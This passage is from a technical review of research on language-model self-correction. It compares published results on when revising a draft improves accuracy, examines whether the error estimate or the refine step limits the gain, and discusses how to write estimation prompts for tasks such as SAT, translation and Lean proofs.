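The neutral wording prevented the collapse but barely improved accuracy. The rise from 75.92% to 76.00% amounts to one more right answer out of 1,221. The four models in the main comparison gained between 0.6 and 1.1 points on average across six datasets. These gains are consistent enough to suggest a real effect, but they are weak support for the paper's title. Liu and colleagues also report much larger gains for the Qwen 2.5 models, including a rise from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K for the 14B model. The 3B model's first answers scored 85.2% on the same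 problems, so something probably went wrong with the 14B model's first answers.

Fairly neutral wording doesn't prevent accuracy loss in every model either. When Huang and colleagues used the prompt "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation," also at temperature 0, GPT-4 Turbo lost 2.5 points on CommonsenseQA in the first round, while Llama-2 fell from 64% to 24%. A method that depends on avoiding the word "correct" is fragile, even if that word still biases the model, as Liu and colleagues could argue.

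Another of their results matters for interpreting the newer papers. They removed the request for reasoning from the first prompt, then had the model reason before giving its verdict in the checking step. Accuracy rose from 75.35% to 75.92%, the same score as a single call whose prompt asked for reasoning, so the second pass only supplied the reasoning that the first prompt had not requested.

### Answers that the model can check

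The most useful recent comparison of tasks is *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, June 2026), which tested five models on several reasoning benchmarks and three word games. One benchmark was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the model has to set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "x1 or not x7", holds. Finding such an assignment is hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. Another benchmark was BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, some of them multiple choice.

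The table gives the outcomes for three of the models, as percentages of all questions:

| Model and benchmark | Before | After | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right both times | Wrong both times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 75.6 | 6.4 |
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6 | 65.0 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 32.5 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
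| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 21.8 | 52.3 |
| Mistral Large, BBEH multiple choice | 27.8 | 26.5 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 18.0 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0 | 85.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 81.1 | 12.0 |

On SAT, Haiku corrected about three quarters of its wrong assignments and spoiled none of the right ones. On BBEH multiple choice, it corrected a fifth of its wrong answers but spoiled more than a third of its right ones, so its score fell by half a point. Its score also fell in the word game Codenames, where it revised too much. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, however, gained about 4 and 6 points on the same BBEH questions. Revised answers beat first answers on every benchmark when results were pooled over the five models.

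Stav and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy it is to verify an answer to each BBEH task. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from revision. Similar ratings of how much reasoning each task needs had a correlation of 0.54. Accuracy rose most on zebra puzzles (logic puzzles about who lives where and owns what), by 16.2 points, and on Web of Lies, by 13.4. It fell by 3.4 points on spotting sarcasm and by 4.3 on recommending films, where there is little to check an answer against. For single models, the correlation between verifiability and gain ranged from 0.13 to 0.68.

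The prompts make these results harder to interpret. The first BBEH prompt for multiple choice describes the model as a "precise multiple-choice answering engine" that must answer with one letter, while the refine prompt allows it to think step by step. That permission should help most on logic puzzles and time arithmetic, so part of the 0.65 may reflect the missing reasoning that Liu and colleagues had already identified. Stav and colleagues checked that their revision prompts added no new information about the task, but that check wouldn't detect added permission to reason.

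The SAT prompts also differ, with an instruction to analyze the formula in the first and to check each clause one by one in the second. Using the second instruction in the first prompt might have closed much of the gap. The very low rate of correct answers that the models spoiled is harder to attribute to the prompts, because it's what one would expect if the models could tell a valid assignment from an invalid one.

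Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, avoids the problem with reasoning because its first prompt asks the model to reason. All five models gained 1 to 7 points there after revision. But four of them started at 16.5% or lower on multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would score 20% if there were five options, so changing answers at random could have raised their scores. Haiku changed more than three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones and still finished 2.5 points ahead, because it had few right answers to begin with.

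Stav and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test long-form writing, summarization or code, or compare revision with alternatives such as majority voting. They call the verifiability analysis "indicative rather than definitive" because models supplied the ratings.

Easy checking doesn't guarantee a gain, either. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24, and anyone who can do simple arithmetic can check the result. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, report these accuracies before and after one round of Self-Refine:

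| Model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 17.4 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.4 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| o3-mini | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7 | 52.0 |

DeepSeek-R1's drop is surprising for a model that had solved most of the puzzles. But Wan and colleagues were promoting their own method and had little reason to tune the older ones. Another method in their comparison took o3-mini from 86.7% to exactly 0% on the same puzzles, which looks more like a formatting or scoring failure than bad arithmetic. A similar failure may explain part of DeepSeek-R1's drop.

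### Reasoning models and small models

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering, and much of their checking already happens inside the draft. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this by inserting errors. A model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model changed a detail such as a decimal point or an operator, and the first model then continued as if the text were its own.

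With planted errors, DeepSeek-R1 solved 89.3% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 96.4% without them. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the two smallest models fell from about 88% to around 10%. Size and training both seem to matter, since the reasoning model QwQ 32B recovered more often than Llama despite being less than half as large. When all the models continued from the same solutions, written by a different model, QwQ solved only 24.0%, so its ability to recover depended on the solutions being in its own writing style. Silver and colleagues note that planted errors may be easier to notice than a model's natural ones.

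A separate round of revision might add less if a model already corrects itself while thinking. Wan and colleagues found that one round of Self-Refine lowered DeepSeek-R1's average score over five reasoning tasks by 8 points and o3-mini's by 3, while it raised GPT-4o's by 2 and Llama-3.3-70B's by 4. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also reports only marginal gains for DeepSeek-V3, which it classes as a reasoning model, and suggests that this is because the model has built-in correction.

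These comparisons don't separate the effect of built-in correction from that of a high starting score. Gemini 3 Pro gained only one point on BBEH multiple choice, but it corrected a quarter of its wrong answers and spoiled about 3% of its right ones, doing better than Haiku on both measures. On RefineBench, where all the models had plenty of room to improve, reasoning models typically did slightly better at unaided revision than the others. Reasoning models probably gain fewer points on the usual benchmarks, but there is little evidence that their built-in checking is the cause.

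Small models have a different problem. Madaan and colleagues (2023) found that Vicuna-13B couldn't reliably write feedback in the required format and often repeated its draft even when given good feedback. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave eight newer models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters a much easier test. After each wrong answer, the model saw the correct answer and wrote itself a hint that didn't reveal it. It then retried the question with the hint in the prompt.

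With hints, accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average. Telling the model only that its answer was wrong and asking again raised accuracy by 2.45 points, so the hints may have added about two points, although the two averages don't cover exactly the same combinations of models and datasets. Reasoning models gained no more than the others. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and many of them contained repetition or made-up continuations of the problem.

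The procedure uses oracle labels, so it isn't intrinsic self-correction. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan treat it as an upper limit on what intrinsic self-correction could achieve, arguing that a model that can't explain its error when shown the answer won't find the error without it. That's reasonable for explaining mistakes in words, but less convincing as a limit on revision in general, because a model could fix a mistake without being able to write a useful hint that doesn't give away the answer.

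### Translation

Translation falls between these cases. There is no single right answer, but the source sentence is in the prompt, so the model has something definite to check the draft against. In the 2025 version of TEaR, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini translate from Chinese, German, Russian and Czech into English. They then compared one round of TEaR with the "Bad Target" and propose-then-rewrite prompts on the same drafts. The average changes were as follows, where XCOMET is a newer metric from the COMET family that also uses the reference translation:

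| Method | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Bad Target" prompt | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| Propose-then-rewrite prompt | +0.12 | +0.08 |
| TEaR | +0.38 | +0.42 |

TEaR improved both scores for all four languages, and every gain was statistically significant. The gains were largest for German (0.80 and 0.66) and smallest for Russian and Chinese (about 0.2). These are small changes from starting scores of about 81 and 93, and many readers might not notice the difference.

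TEaR revised about a third of its English-to-Chinese drafts. The average COMETKiwi score rose by 0.26, or about 0.8 per revised draft. The average MQM score improved from 3.70 to 3.18, equivalent to removing roughly one and a half minor errors per revised draft. The MQM improvement is less reliable because GPT-4 Turbo assigned the scores, and the loop may have removed the errors that GPT models tend to flag, whether or not a human annotator would have marked them.

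*IRB-MT at WMT25 Translation Task* (Grubišić and Korenčić, 2025) provides similar evidence from a competition entry that used Gemma3-12B, a fairly small open model, with one round of refinement. The system ranked above the organizers' plain Gemma3-12B on a combination of automatic metrics for 29 of 31 language pairs, all except Czech–German and English–Maasai. However, the two systems may have differed in other ways, such as whether they translated one paragraph at a time. When Grubišić and Korenčić compared their own drafts and revisions using a single metric, the revisions scored about the same or only slightly better for most pairs.

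### The optimistic and the sceptical reading

The optimistic case rests on the difference between producing an answer and checking one. A model writes its draft word by word, without access to the text that will follow, but in the estimate step it can use the whole draft. When checking is easier than writing, the model can apply knowledge that it failed to use the first time. On this view, the early failures came from prompts that presumed an error or from questions where checking is as hard as answering. The SAT results fit this explanation well, as does the finding that the CommonsenseQA collapse disappeared with a neutral prompt.

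The neutral prompt brought gains of only about a point, and strong models barely improved over five turns in RefineBench, even though the law and humanities essays there can at least be checked against the question. Both results weaken the case for unaided revision. DeepSeek-R1's losses on the Game of 24 also weaken it, unless they turn out to be a formatting problem.

Sceptics ask, as Huang and colleagues do, why a model that can give the better answer doesn't give it the first time. The second call brings no new information about the task, so any gain must come from luck or from something the first call lacked, such as a clear instruction or room to reason. This explains a surprising number of the successes. Constrained generation improved because the first prompt was vague, the oracle results on multiple choice are close to what guessing would give, and the BBEH gains may come largely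 from room to reason.

That explanation fits SAT less well. The clause-by-clause check may just be more reasoning, which one longer call could have included. But the five models repaired about two thirds of their wrong assignments on average and spoiled almost none of the right ones, and most people would call a check that works this well self-correction. Stav and colleagues didn't run the single longer call needed to judge whether the separate call is worth making.

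TEaR's results are also hard for a sceptic to explain, because all three methods revised the same drafts with the same model and only the one with a separate estimation step clearly improved them. The sceptic's best reply is that TEaR's estimation prompt also contains a detailed list of error categories, which the other two prompts lack. That list may have produced the gain, in which case adding it to the propose-then-rewrite prompt would give much the same result with fewer model calls.

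## Finding whether the estimate or the revision limits the gain

When a self-correction loop gains little, as TEaR does in translation, the cause could be weak estimates or weak rewriting. The final scores don't show which one needs improving. A better estimation prompt won't help if the model can't repair the errors it finds, while errors that the estimate missed will remain even with a stronger refiner.

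### The swap test

Improving one step at a time can show whether the error estimates or the revisions limit the gain. In the first test, the drafts and the refine step stay the same, but better error estimates replace the originals. The second test uses the same drafts and the original estimates with a better refine step. The step whose replacement raises the score more is probably the one limiting the gain.

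In the earlier example, 800 of 1,000 drafts are right, f is 0.1, and r, g and d are all 0.5. Suppose a better estimator would raise r to 0.8 and halve f to 0.05, while a better refiner would raise g to 0.7 and lower d to 0.3.

| Estimate | Refine step | Repaired | Spoiled | New accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Original | 50 | 40 | 81.0% |
| Better | Original | 80 | 20 | 86.0% |
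| Original | Better | 70 | 24 | 84.6% |
| Better | Better | 112 | 12 | 90.0% |

Here the estimate limits the gain slightly more than the revision does. The last row is also worth running because the two rates multiply. If the estimate catches almost no errors, a better refiner will look useless, even though it might help a lot once the estimate improves.

The result also depends on how good the replacements are. If you replace the estimate with a professional's error marks but the refiner with only a slightly newer one, the test will nearly always show that the estimate limits the gain, because the estimate got a much better replacement.

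Replacing the estimate with a better one may give away part of the answer, which leaves less for the refine step to do. One way to check is to supply the information in stages, first that there is an error, then what it is, then how to fix it. A better refiner can see the original question or source sentence, so it may ignore the estimate and produce its own answer. Running the new refiner without any estimate would show how much of the gain comes from it answering on its own.

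### Better estimates, same refiner

In a 2024 preprint, Feng and colleagues swapped the estimates used for Chinese–English translation, comparing GPT-3.5-turbo's own few-shot estimates with a gold standard that GPT-4 produced with human help. The table shows the average change in COMET after refinement, grouped by the type of error listed in the estimate.

| Reported error | GPT-3.5, few-shot | GPT-4 with human help |
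| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistranslation | +0.84 | +3.34 |
| Omission | −1.16 | +4.34 |
| Untranslated text | +18.42 | +31.09 |
| Awkward style | +1.09 | +1.53 |
| Grammar | +0.11 | +4.14 |
| Inappropriate terminology | −0.10 | +1.37 |

The better estimate comes with the larger gain in every row, but each estimator sorted the sentences by its own labels, so the two figures in a row cover different sentences. The +0.84 is the average for sentences where GPT-3.5 reported a mistranslation, including any false alarms, while the +3.34 is the average for those where GPT-4 and its human helper reported one. If GPT-4 and its helper picked out worse drafts, those drafts had more room to improve. Some rows may also cover only a few sentences, since the test set had only 200.

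Feng and colleagues also report that the loop's COMET score rose with the quality of the estimate. They call estimation a critical bottleneck, which is plausible, but their measurement was less clean than it appears in this table.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) reports a cleaner experiment on reasoning tasks. It uses 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five mechanical tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or closing brackets in the right order. Each solution was labelled with its first wrong step, if it had one. Human annotators with no special expertise labelled four of the tasks and agreed almost perfectly. Models did much worse at finding the mistakes. With the best prompting method for each, GPT-4 correctly located the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of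 the solutions, and PaLM 2 did so in 24.7%.

To test correction separately, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 its own solution up to the wrong step and had it write a different version of that step, then continue from there. As a control, they did the same from a randomly chosen step. The figures are percentages of the originally wrong or originally right answers.

| Task | Repaired, true location | Repaired, random location | Spoiled, true location | Spoiled, random location |
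| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Closing brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

Knowing the true location of the mistake roughly doubled the repairs on most tasks and more than tripled them on brackets. Tyen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is finding mistakes. But PaLM 2 still failed to repair between 56% and 82% of its wrong answers when it had the right location, so the phrase "can correct them" in the paper's title somewhat overstates the result. Their refine step was weak, though, because it gave PaLM 2 no explanation of the mistake and only one restart, and the new solution could go wrong again later.

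Giving the model the exact location of an error also turned some right answers into wrong ones. A solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step, and an estimator that looks for faulty steps will flag it. For the shuffled objects task, Tyen and colleagues calculate that a starting accuracy of 50% would rise to 68.6%, but a starting accuracy of 99% would fall to 92.8%.

They then simulated estimators of different quality by mixing true error locations with wrong ones. The number of right answers that revision made wrong stopped falling once about 65% of the locations were correct. PaLM 2 was far below that level. A small classifier that they trained to find mistakes beat PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy stayed below 40% on all five.

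### Feedback from users and checklists

A better estimate also helps a lot with newer models and ordinary chat requests. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) uses 1,000 cases from public chat logs in which a user had complained about a reply or corrected it. A model revised each reply with or without the user's feedback in the prompt. Including the feedback raised the share of revisions that resolved the user's issue from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the smaller Qwen3-8B.

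These figures have two weaknesses. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether the revision had done what the user asked, but a refiner that hasn't seen the request can only guess what that was. The judge also agreed only weakly with human annotators on these cases (Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Agreement was much better, at 0.81, on a second dataset in which each answer had a known error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model plant one error in each of 2,000 answers, for example by reversing a condition or swapping one software library for another. They then tried feedback of three strengths. The figures are the percentage of answers in which the refiner fixed the error.

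| Feedback in the prompt | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| There is a problem | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What the problem is | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Telling Qwen3-8B that there was a problem added about 10 points, and naming the problem added another 6. Explaining the fix added 15 more, but that helps with the revision rather than improving the error estimate. So only about half of the small model's benefit came from knowing what was wrong. This split is rough because the two middle rows cover just 400 of the answers. Unlike in a normal loop, another model, o3, wrote the original answers, and every one of them contained an error, so the experiment can't show what happens when the feedback is a false alarm.

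RefineBench, the benchmark on which unaided revision barely helped, allows a similar comparison for larger models. Lee and colleagues pass an answer only if it meets every item on its checklist. They tested two models with the whole checklist in the refine prompt, and all 34 models with only the items the previous answer had failed. The figures are pass rates, in percent.

| Information in the refine prompt | Llama-3.1-70B, one revision | Llama-3.1-70B, four revisions | Gemini 2.5 Pro, one revision | Gemini 2.5 Pro, four revisions |
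| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.8 | 4.6 | 30.7 | 31.3 |
| Whole checklist | 45.0 | 48.2 | 70.7 | 75.8 |
| Failed items only | 43.2 | 69.7 | 76.4 | 94.7 |

A model given the whole checklist still has to identify which items its answer fails. After one revision, this made little difference. Llama did slightly better with the whole checklist than with only the failed items, and Gemini did slightly worse. At that stage, the models were limited mainly by not having the criteria, and once given them, they could find many of their own failures.

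The difference appeared in later revisions, where pointing out the failures kept helping but the checklist alone did little more. The remaining failures were presumably on items that the models thought they had already met. When Lee and colleagues gave models only half of the items, the models fixed those but still had trouble with the rest.

Some checklist items do more than estimate errors, because they contain parts of the solution. One programming problem requires the solver to work out the longest program that fits certain limits, and its checklist gives the answer, 366 characters. It also gives the faster of two operations for recognizing a symbol. The models wrote their first answers without the checklist, so a single call with the checklist in the prompt might have achieved much of the gain, as it did for constrained generation.

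### Better refiners, same estimate

Feng and colleagues also made the reverse swap, giving the same drafts and estimates from one model to three different refiners. The table shows the average change in COMET for the flagged drafts.

| Drafts and estimates | Language pair | Refined by GPT-3.5 | Refined by Gemini-Pro | Refined by Claude-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-Pro | English–Russian | +4.97 | +2.65 | +4.34 |
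| Gemini-Pro | English–German | +2.90 | +1.19 | +0.62 |
| Gemini-Pro | Hebrew–English | +4.86 | +2.74 | +3.37 |
| Gemini-Pro | Chinese–English | +2.98 | +0.60 | +1.70 |
| GPT-3.5 | English–Russian | +0.75 | +0.93 | +2.84 |
| GPT-3.5 | English–German | +1.27 | +0.39 | −1.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | Hebrew–English | +0.13 | +0.11 | +0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 | Chinese–English | +0.83 | −0.48 | −0.16 |

Within each row, all the refiners worked on the same sentences with the same estimates, so this comparison is fairer than the one between estimates. Gemini-Pro's refine step clearly limited the gain from its own loop. Using GPT-3.5 for that step instead nearly doubled the gain for Russian and Hebrew and made it about five times as large for Chinese.

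On GPT-3.5's drafts, Claude-2 was a much better refiner than GPT-3.5 for Russian, but GPT-3.5 was the best refiner for German and Chinese. The limiting step can therefore change with the language pair, even for the same model.

Feng and colleagues swapped both the estimates and the refiner only for Chinese–English with GPT-3.5. Better estimates raised the gain and different refiners lowered it. This suggests that the estimate limits the gain, but neither of the other refiners was better than GPT-3.5 at this language pair. Feng and colleagues did not test a stronger refiner, such as GPT-4, with GPT-3.5's estimates.

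It is also unclear whether GPT-3.5 made better use of Gemini-Pro's estimates or just translated the sentences better. The refine prompt includes the source, so GPT-3.5 could have translated from it without using the estimates, and Feng and colleagues don't report a run that refines these drafts without them. They give separate scores for translation ability, and GPT-3.5 beats Gemini-Pro on COMET in three of the four pairs. But those scores may not measure plain translation, because GPT-3.5's Chinese–English scores are identical to those for the final output of the full TEaR loop.

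### When the feedback is already exact

A proof checker never misses an invalid proof, so if repairs still fail, the refine step is the more likely cause. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) tests this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Li and Li chose difficult competition problems and paired each with one failed proof by the model under test. They tested Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model, with its thinking mode off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialist.

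For each prompt, the model had four tries at every problem. The table shows how many problems it solved at least once.

| What the prompt adds to the theorem and the instruction | Qwen (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover (of 137) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 45 | 34 |
| Notice that an earlier attempt failed | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice, failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
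| Notice, failed proof and a similar error message from another problem | 27 | 12 |
| Notice and the error message, without the proof | 41 | 30 |
| Notice and a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

The estimate helped Qwen's repairs a lot. When the prompt contained the failed proof, adding the checker's error message raised the number of solved problems from 18 to 40, while a message from a different problem helped much less. But repair with the correct message was still no better than starting again, which solved 45. The message did not measurably help DeepSeek-Prover, which solved about a third as many problems by repair as by starting again.

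Much of the harm came from having the failed proof in the prompt. Qwen returned an exact copy of it in 16.6% of its tries, and DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8%. When Li and Li substituted a failed proof of a different theorem, the copying almost disappeared and the success rates recovered. This doesn't prove that copying caused the failures, but it shows that not all proof-like text in the prompt does the same harm.

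Without the failed proof, the right error message worked no better than a wrong one. An operator who removes the draft to avoid copying may therefore also lose the benefit of the estimate.

The kind of error mattered too. Qwen's improvement came mostly from 50 problems for which the failed proof used the syntax of Lean 3, an obsolete version. The error message raised the number solved from 8 to 25 on those problems, and from 10 to 15 on the other 117. An error message is most useful when it points to something the model already knows how to fix. Every unknown name that the checker flagged in DeepSeek-Prover's failed proofs had been valid in an older version of the mathematics library, and the model may not have known the new names.

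Li and Li also ran longer loops of up to 64 attempts on 11 problems per model. Repair with error messages solved 44.5% of Qwen's runs, compared with an estimated 62.8% for independent retries. For DeepSeek-Prover, the figures were 24.5% and 75.3%. With so few problems, Qwen's difference could be due to chance, but DeepSeek-Prover's is too large for that. All these results come from hard problems and fairly small models, so they may not hold for easier problems or stronger provers.

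*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a related problem on nine tasks with clear right answers, including competition maths, science questions and multiplication. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, and a full solution if one was available, and wrote feedback. A filter removed the final answer from the feedback. The solver could try up to ten times and stopped as soon as it was right.

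Jiang and colleagues estimated the accuracy that each solver would reach if it used all the sound feedback. Every solver, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, levelled off below that accuracy. Even the best fell 15–25% short on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and 3–8% short on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

They then had o4-mini classify the errors that Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds. On the four datasets they report, it attributed between 63% and 100% of the errors to Claude's failure to use feedback that was clear and accurate, and at most 31% to faulty feedback. Human annotators checked a sample of its labels and agreed with 96% of them. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so some of the percentages must be based on very few errors.

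These percentages describe the errors left after unusually good feedback, so they don't show what limits a loop with ordinary estimates. In the same study, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with the detailed feedback, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong, and 96.5% on GPQA, 10.6 points more. The better estimate removed many errors, and most of those that remained were failures of revision.

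As in the Lean experiments, the solvers tended to repeat themselves. On multiple-choice questions, they often went back to the same one or two options, even after feedback that those were wrong. Jiang and colleagues got better results by sampling 25 new answers and discarding any the solver had already tried, though accuracy stayed below the target. Neither the solver's initial confidence nor its likely familiarity with the topic predicted the problem.

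Small models can also fail to act on explicit feedback. In RefineBench, Llama-3.1-8B passed 30.1% of the problems after four revisions with the items it had failed listed in the prompt, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 passed 22.7%. Most of the proprietary reasoning models passed more than 90%. GPT-5 was a surprising exception, finishing at 79.0% despite having one of the best first-answer scores, while the older and smaller o3-mini reached 98.2%.

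### Experiments that mix the two steps

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* measures error detection, location and correction in separate calls, using the wrong solutions that three models gave to 500 of the harder GSM8K problems.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Flagged as wrong | Corrected without a location | Corrected with a location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
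| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

Supplying the location made GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku much worse at correction. The abstract reports that it hurt all the models, but DeepSeek went from 5 corrections to 8, which is too few to mean much either way. Tyen and colleagues found that locations helped, but the locations in this experiment came from the model that had made the mistake, and nobody checked whether they were right. The experiment suggests that a poor location can be worse than none, but it doesn't test what a better estimate would do.

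The detection and correction rates give a rough idea of which step limits the gain, since by the earlier formula it is the one with the lower rate. In a loop that revises only flagged drafts, the estimate would limit Claude 3 Haiku, which flags 10% of its wrong solutions but can correct about 29%. The refine step would limit GPT-3.5, which flags 82% and can correct about 27%.

This is only a guess because the correction prompt didn't tell the model that its solution was wrong, and doing so might have raised the correction rate. The detection test also included no correct solutions. GPT-3.5 may flag nearly every solution, right or wrong, in which case its 82% doesn't show that it can detect errors well.

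An older result shows that a low repair rate can easily mislead. *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to correct wrong solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. GPT-4 corrected 37.5% of LLaMA-2-70B's wrong solutions and 26.9% of GPT-3.5's, but only 217 of its own 2,696 (8.0%).

GPT-4 had to find the mistake and fix it in one call, returning the incorrect step, an explanation and a corrected solution. The prompt contained the question, the wrong solution, four worked examples of corrections and a warning that the solutions "may contain errors". It did not include the right answer or the location of the mistake. The 8.0% therefore reflects both failures to find the mistake and failures to fix it, and the data don't distinguish between them.

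An and colleagues suggest that the questions GPT-4 gets wrong are harder, which would explain the result more simply than blindness to its own mistakes. The benchmark scores they list support this. GPT-4 solved 42.5% of the MATH test questions and LLaMA-2-70B solved 13.5%. If GPT-4 can solve everything that LLaMA can, it would also solve about a third of the questions LLaMA gets wrong, even without seeing LLaMA's work. The 37.5% repair rate is barely higher than that. A fair comparison would use wrong solutions by both models to the same questions.

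### Where each step has been the limit

The estimate has limited the gain for models that could do the task but didn't know something specific about the draft, such as which step was wrong or which requirement it missed. The large models in RefineBench are the clearest example. PaLM 2's results on mechanical tasks fit this pattern only partly, because giving the model the correct location of an error helped a lot but still left most errors uncorrected.

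Better error estimates don't help when the refine step is the limit. This has happened when the fix required knowledge or skill that the model lacked, as with small models and perhaps with the renamed Lean functions, and when having the draft in the prompt led the model to repeat the same answer.

As the estimate improves, a larger share of the remaining errors are ones the model can't fix, so the refine step, rather than the estimate, comes to limit the gain. That is why Jiang and colleagues could find large gains from better feedback and also blame most of the remaining errors on revision. Tests of the same model can therefore give opposite answers about which step limits the gain, depending on whether the estimate is weak or nearly perfect.

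The claim that the estimate usually limits the gain is reasonable for capable models on tasks they can nearly do, but the evidence does not establish it as a general rule. The experiments that favour it mostly replaced an ordinary estimate with a nearly perfect one but did not make a comparable improvement to the refine step. Several of the better estimates also contained part of the solution. Of these studies, only TEaR tried both replacements in the same loop, and it used only a few hundred sentences.

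Anyone with a working loop can run the more informative half of the test for about $200, at the MQM annotation price given earlier. A person marks the errors in about 200 drafts, some right and some wrong, without suggesting fixes, and the existing refine step then revises the drafts using those marks. If the results improve sharply, the estimate is worth working on. If they barely change, it makes more sense to try a stronger refiner, or to discard the draft and start again.

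## Writing the estimation prompt, with or without worked examples

Rewording the estimation prompt is the easiest way to try to improve the error estimate. The operator has to choose what the model should report about a draft and whether to show it a few example drafts with their errors marked.

### What to ask for

An error estimate can be a single number. That may be enough for the operator's code to decide which drafts to revise, but it doesn't identify what the refiner should change. Error spans mark the exact words that contain each error. A full MQM annotation adds each error's type and severity.

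In 2025, Feng and colleagues compared scores, error spans and full annotations on 2,037 English–Chinese draft translations by GPT-4o mini. They took the scores and spans from XCOMET, which can rate a whole translation or mark its errors by severity. GPT-4o mini produced the full annotations of its own drafts.

| Feedback in the refine prompt | Drafts revised | COMETKiwi | XCOMET | MQM score (lower is better) |
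| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the drafts themselves) | – | 82.07 | 87.75 | 3.70 |
| XCOMET's score | 1,740 | 82.08 | 87.68 | 3.57 |
| XCOMET's error spans | 1,417 | 82.27 | 88.01 | 3.61 |
| GPT-4o mini's MQM annotations | 693 | 82.33 | 87.99 | 3.18 |

By MQM score, the annotations were clearly the best feedback. They improved revised drafts by about 1.5 points each, compared with 0.15 for XCOMET's score and 0.13 for its spans. But the annotations came from a different estimator, GPT-4o mini, which may have picked worse drafts to revise or found more of the real errors. In either case, the type labels had little to do with the improvement. The refine prompts also differed: the one with the score asked for a translation that "might have a higher COMET score", and only the one with annotations told the model to find each error, fix it and reread the result as a native speaker.

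The metrics aren't neutral either. XCOMET's spans scored best on XCOMET, and the MQM annotations scored best on the MQM score, which GPT-4 Turbo calculated with a similar prompt. The fairest comparison is between XCOMET's score and its spans, since both come from the same estimator. The spans did better on both COMET metrics, but the number alone did slightly better on the MQM score.

There is some evidence that error spans help the refiner more than a score does, but almost none on whether it also needs the error type. A cleaner test would be to remove the types, then the severities, then the spans from one set of annotations, and run the same refine prompt on each version. Anyone with a working loop can do this without generating new estimates.

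If the estimate includes spans, the prompt should ask for the words, not their positions. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, asked four models for both. At least 80% of the positions pointed to text that didn't match the words the model had quoted, so they searched for the quoted words instead. However, a quoted comma or "the" may occur several times in a sentence. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) reports that 21% of error spans in one English–German dataset aren't unique. Asking for a few neighbouring words as well should resolve most of these cases.

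A longer list of error types isn't always better. In *Rubric-as-Experts*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) varied how many MQM subtypes they described to two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. With more subtypes, the models found more of the real errors but also raised more false alarms. The best results came from training small classifiers to pick a list for each translation and to skip translations that looked correct. Letting the model choose the relevant types itself, with no training, gave worse results.

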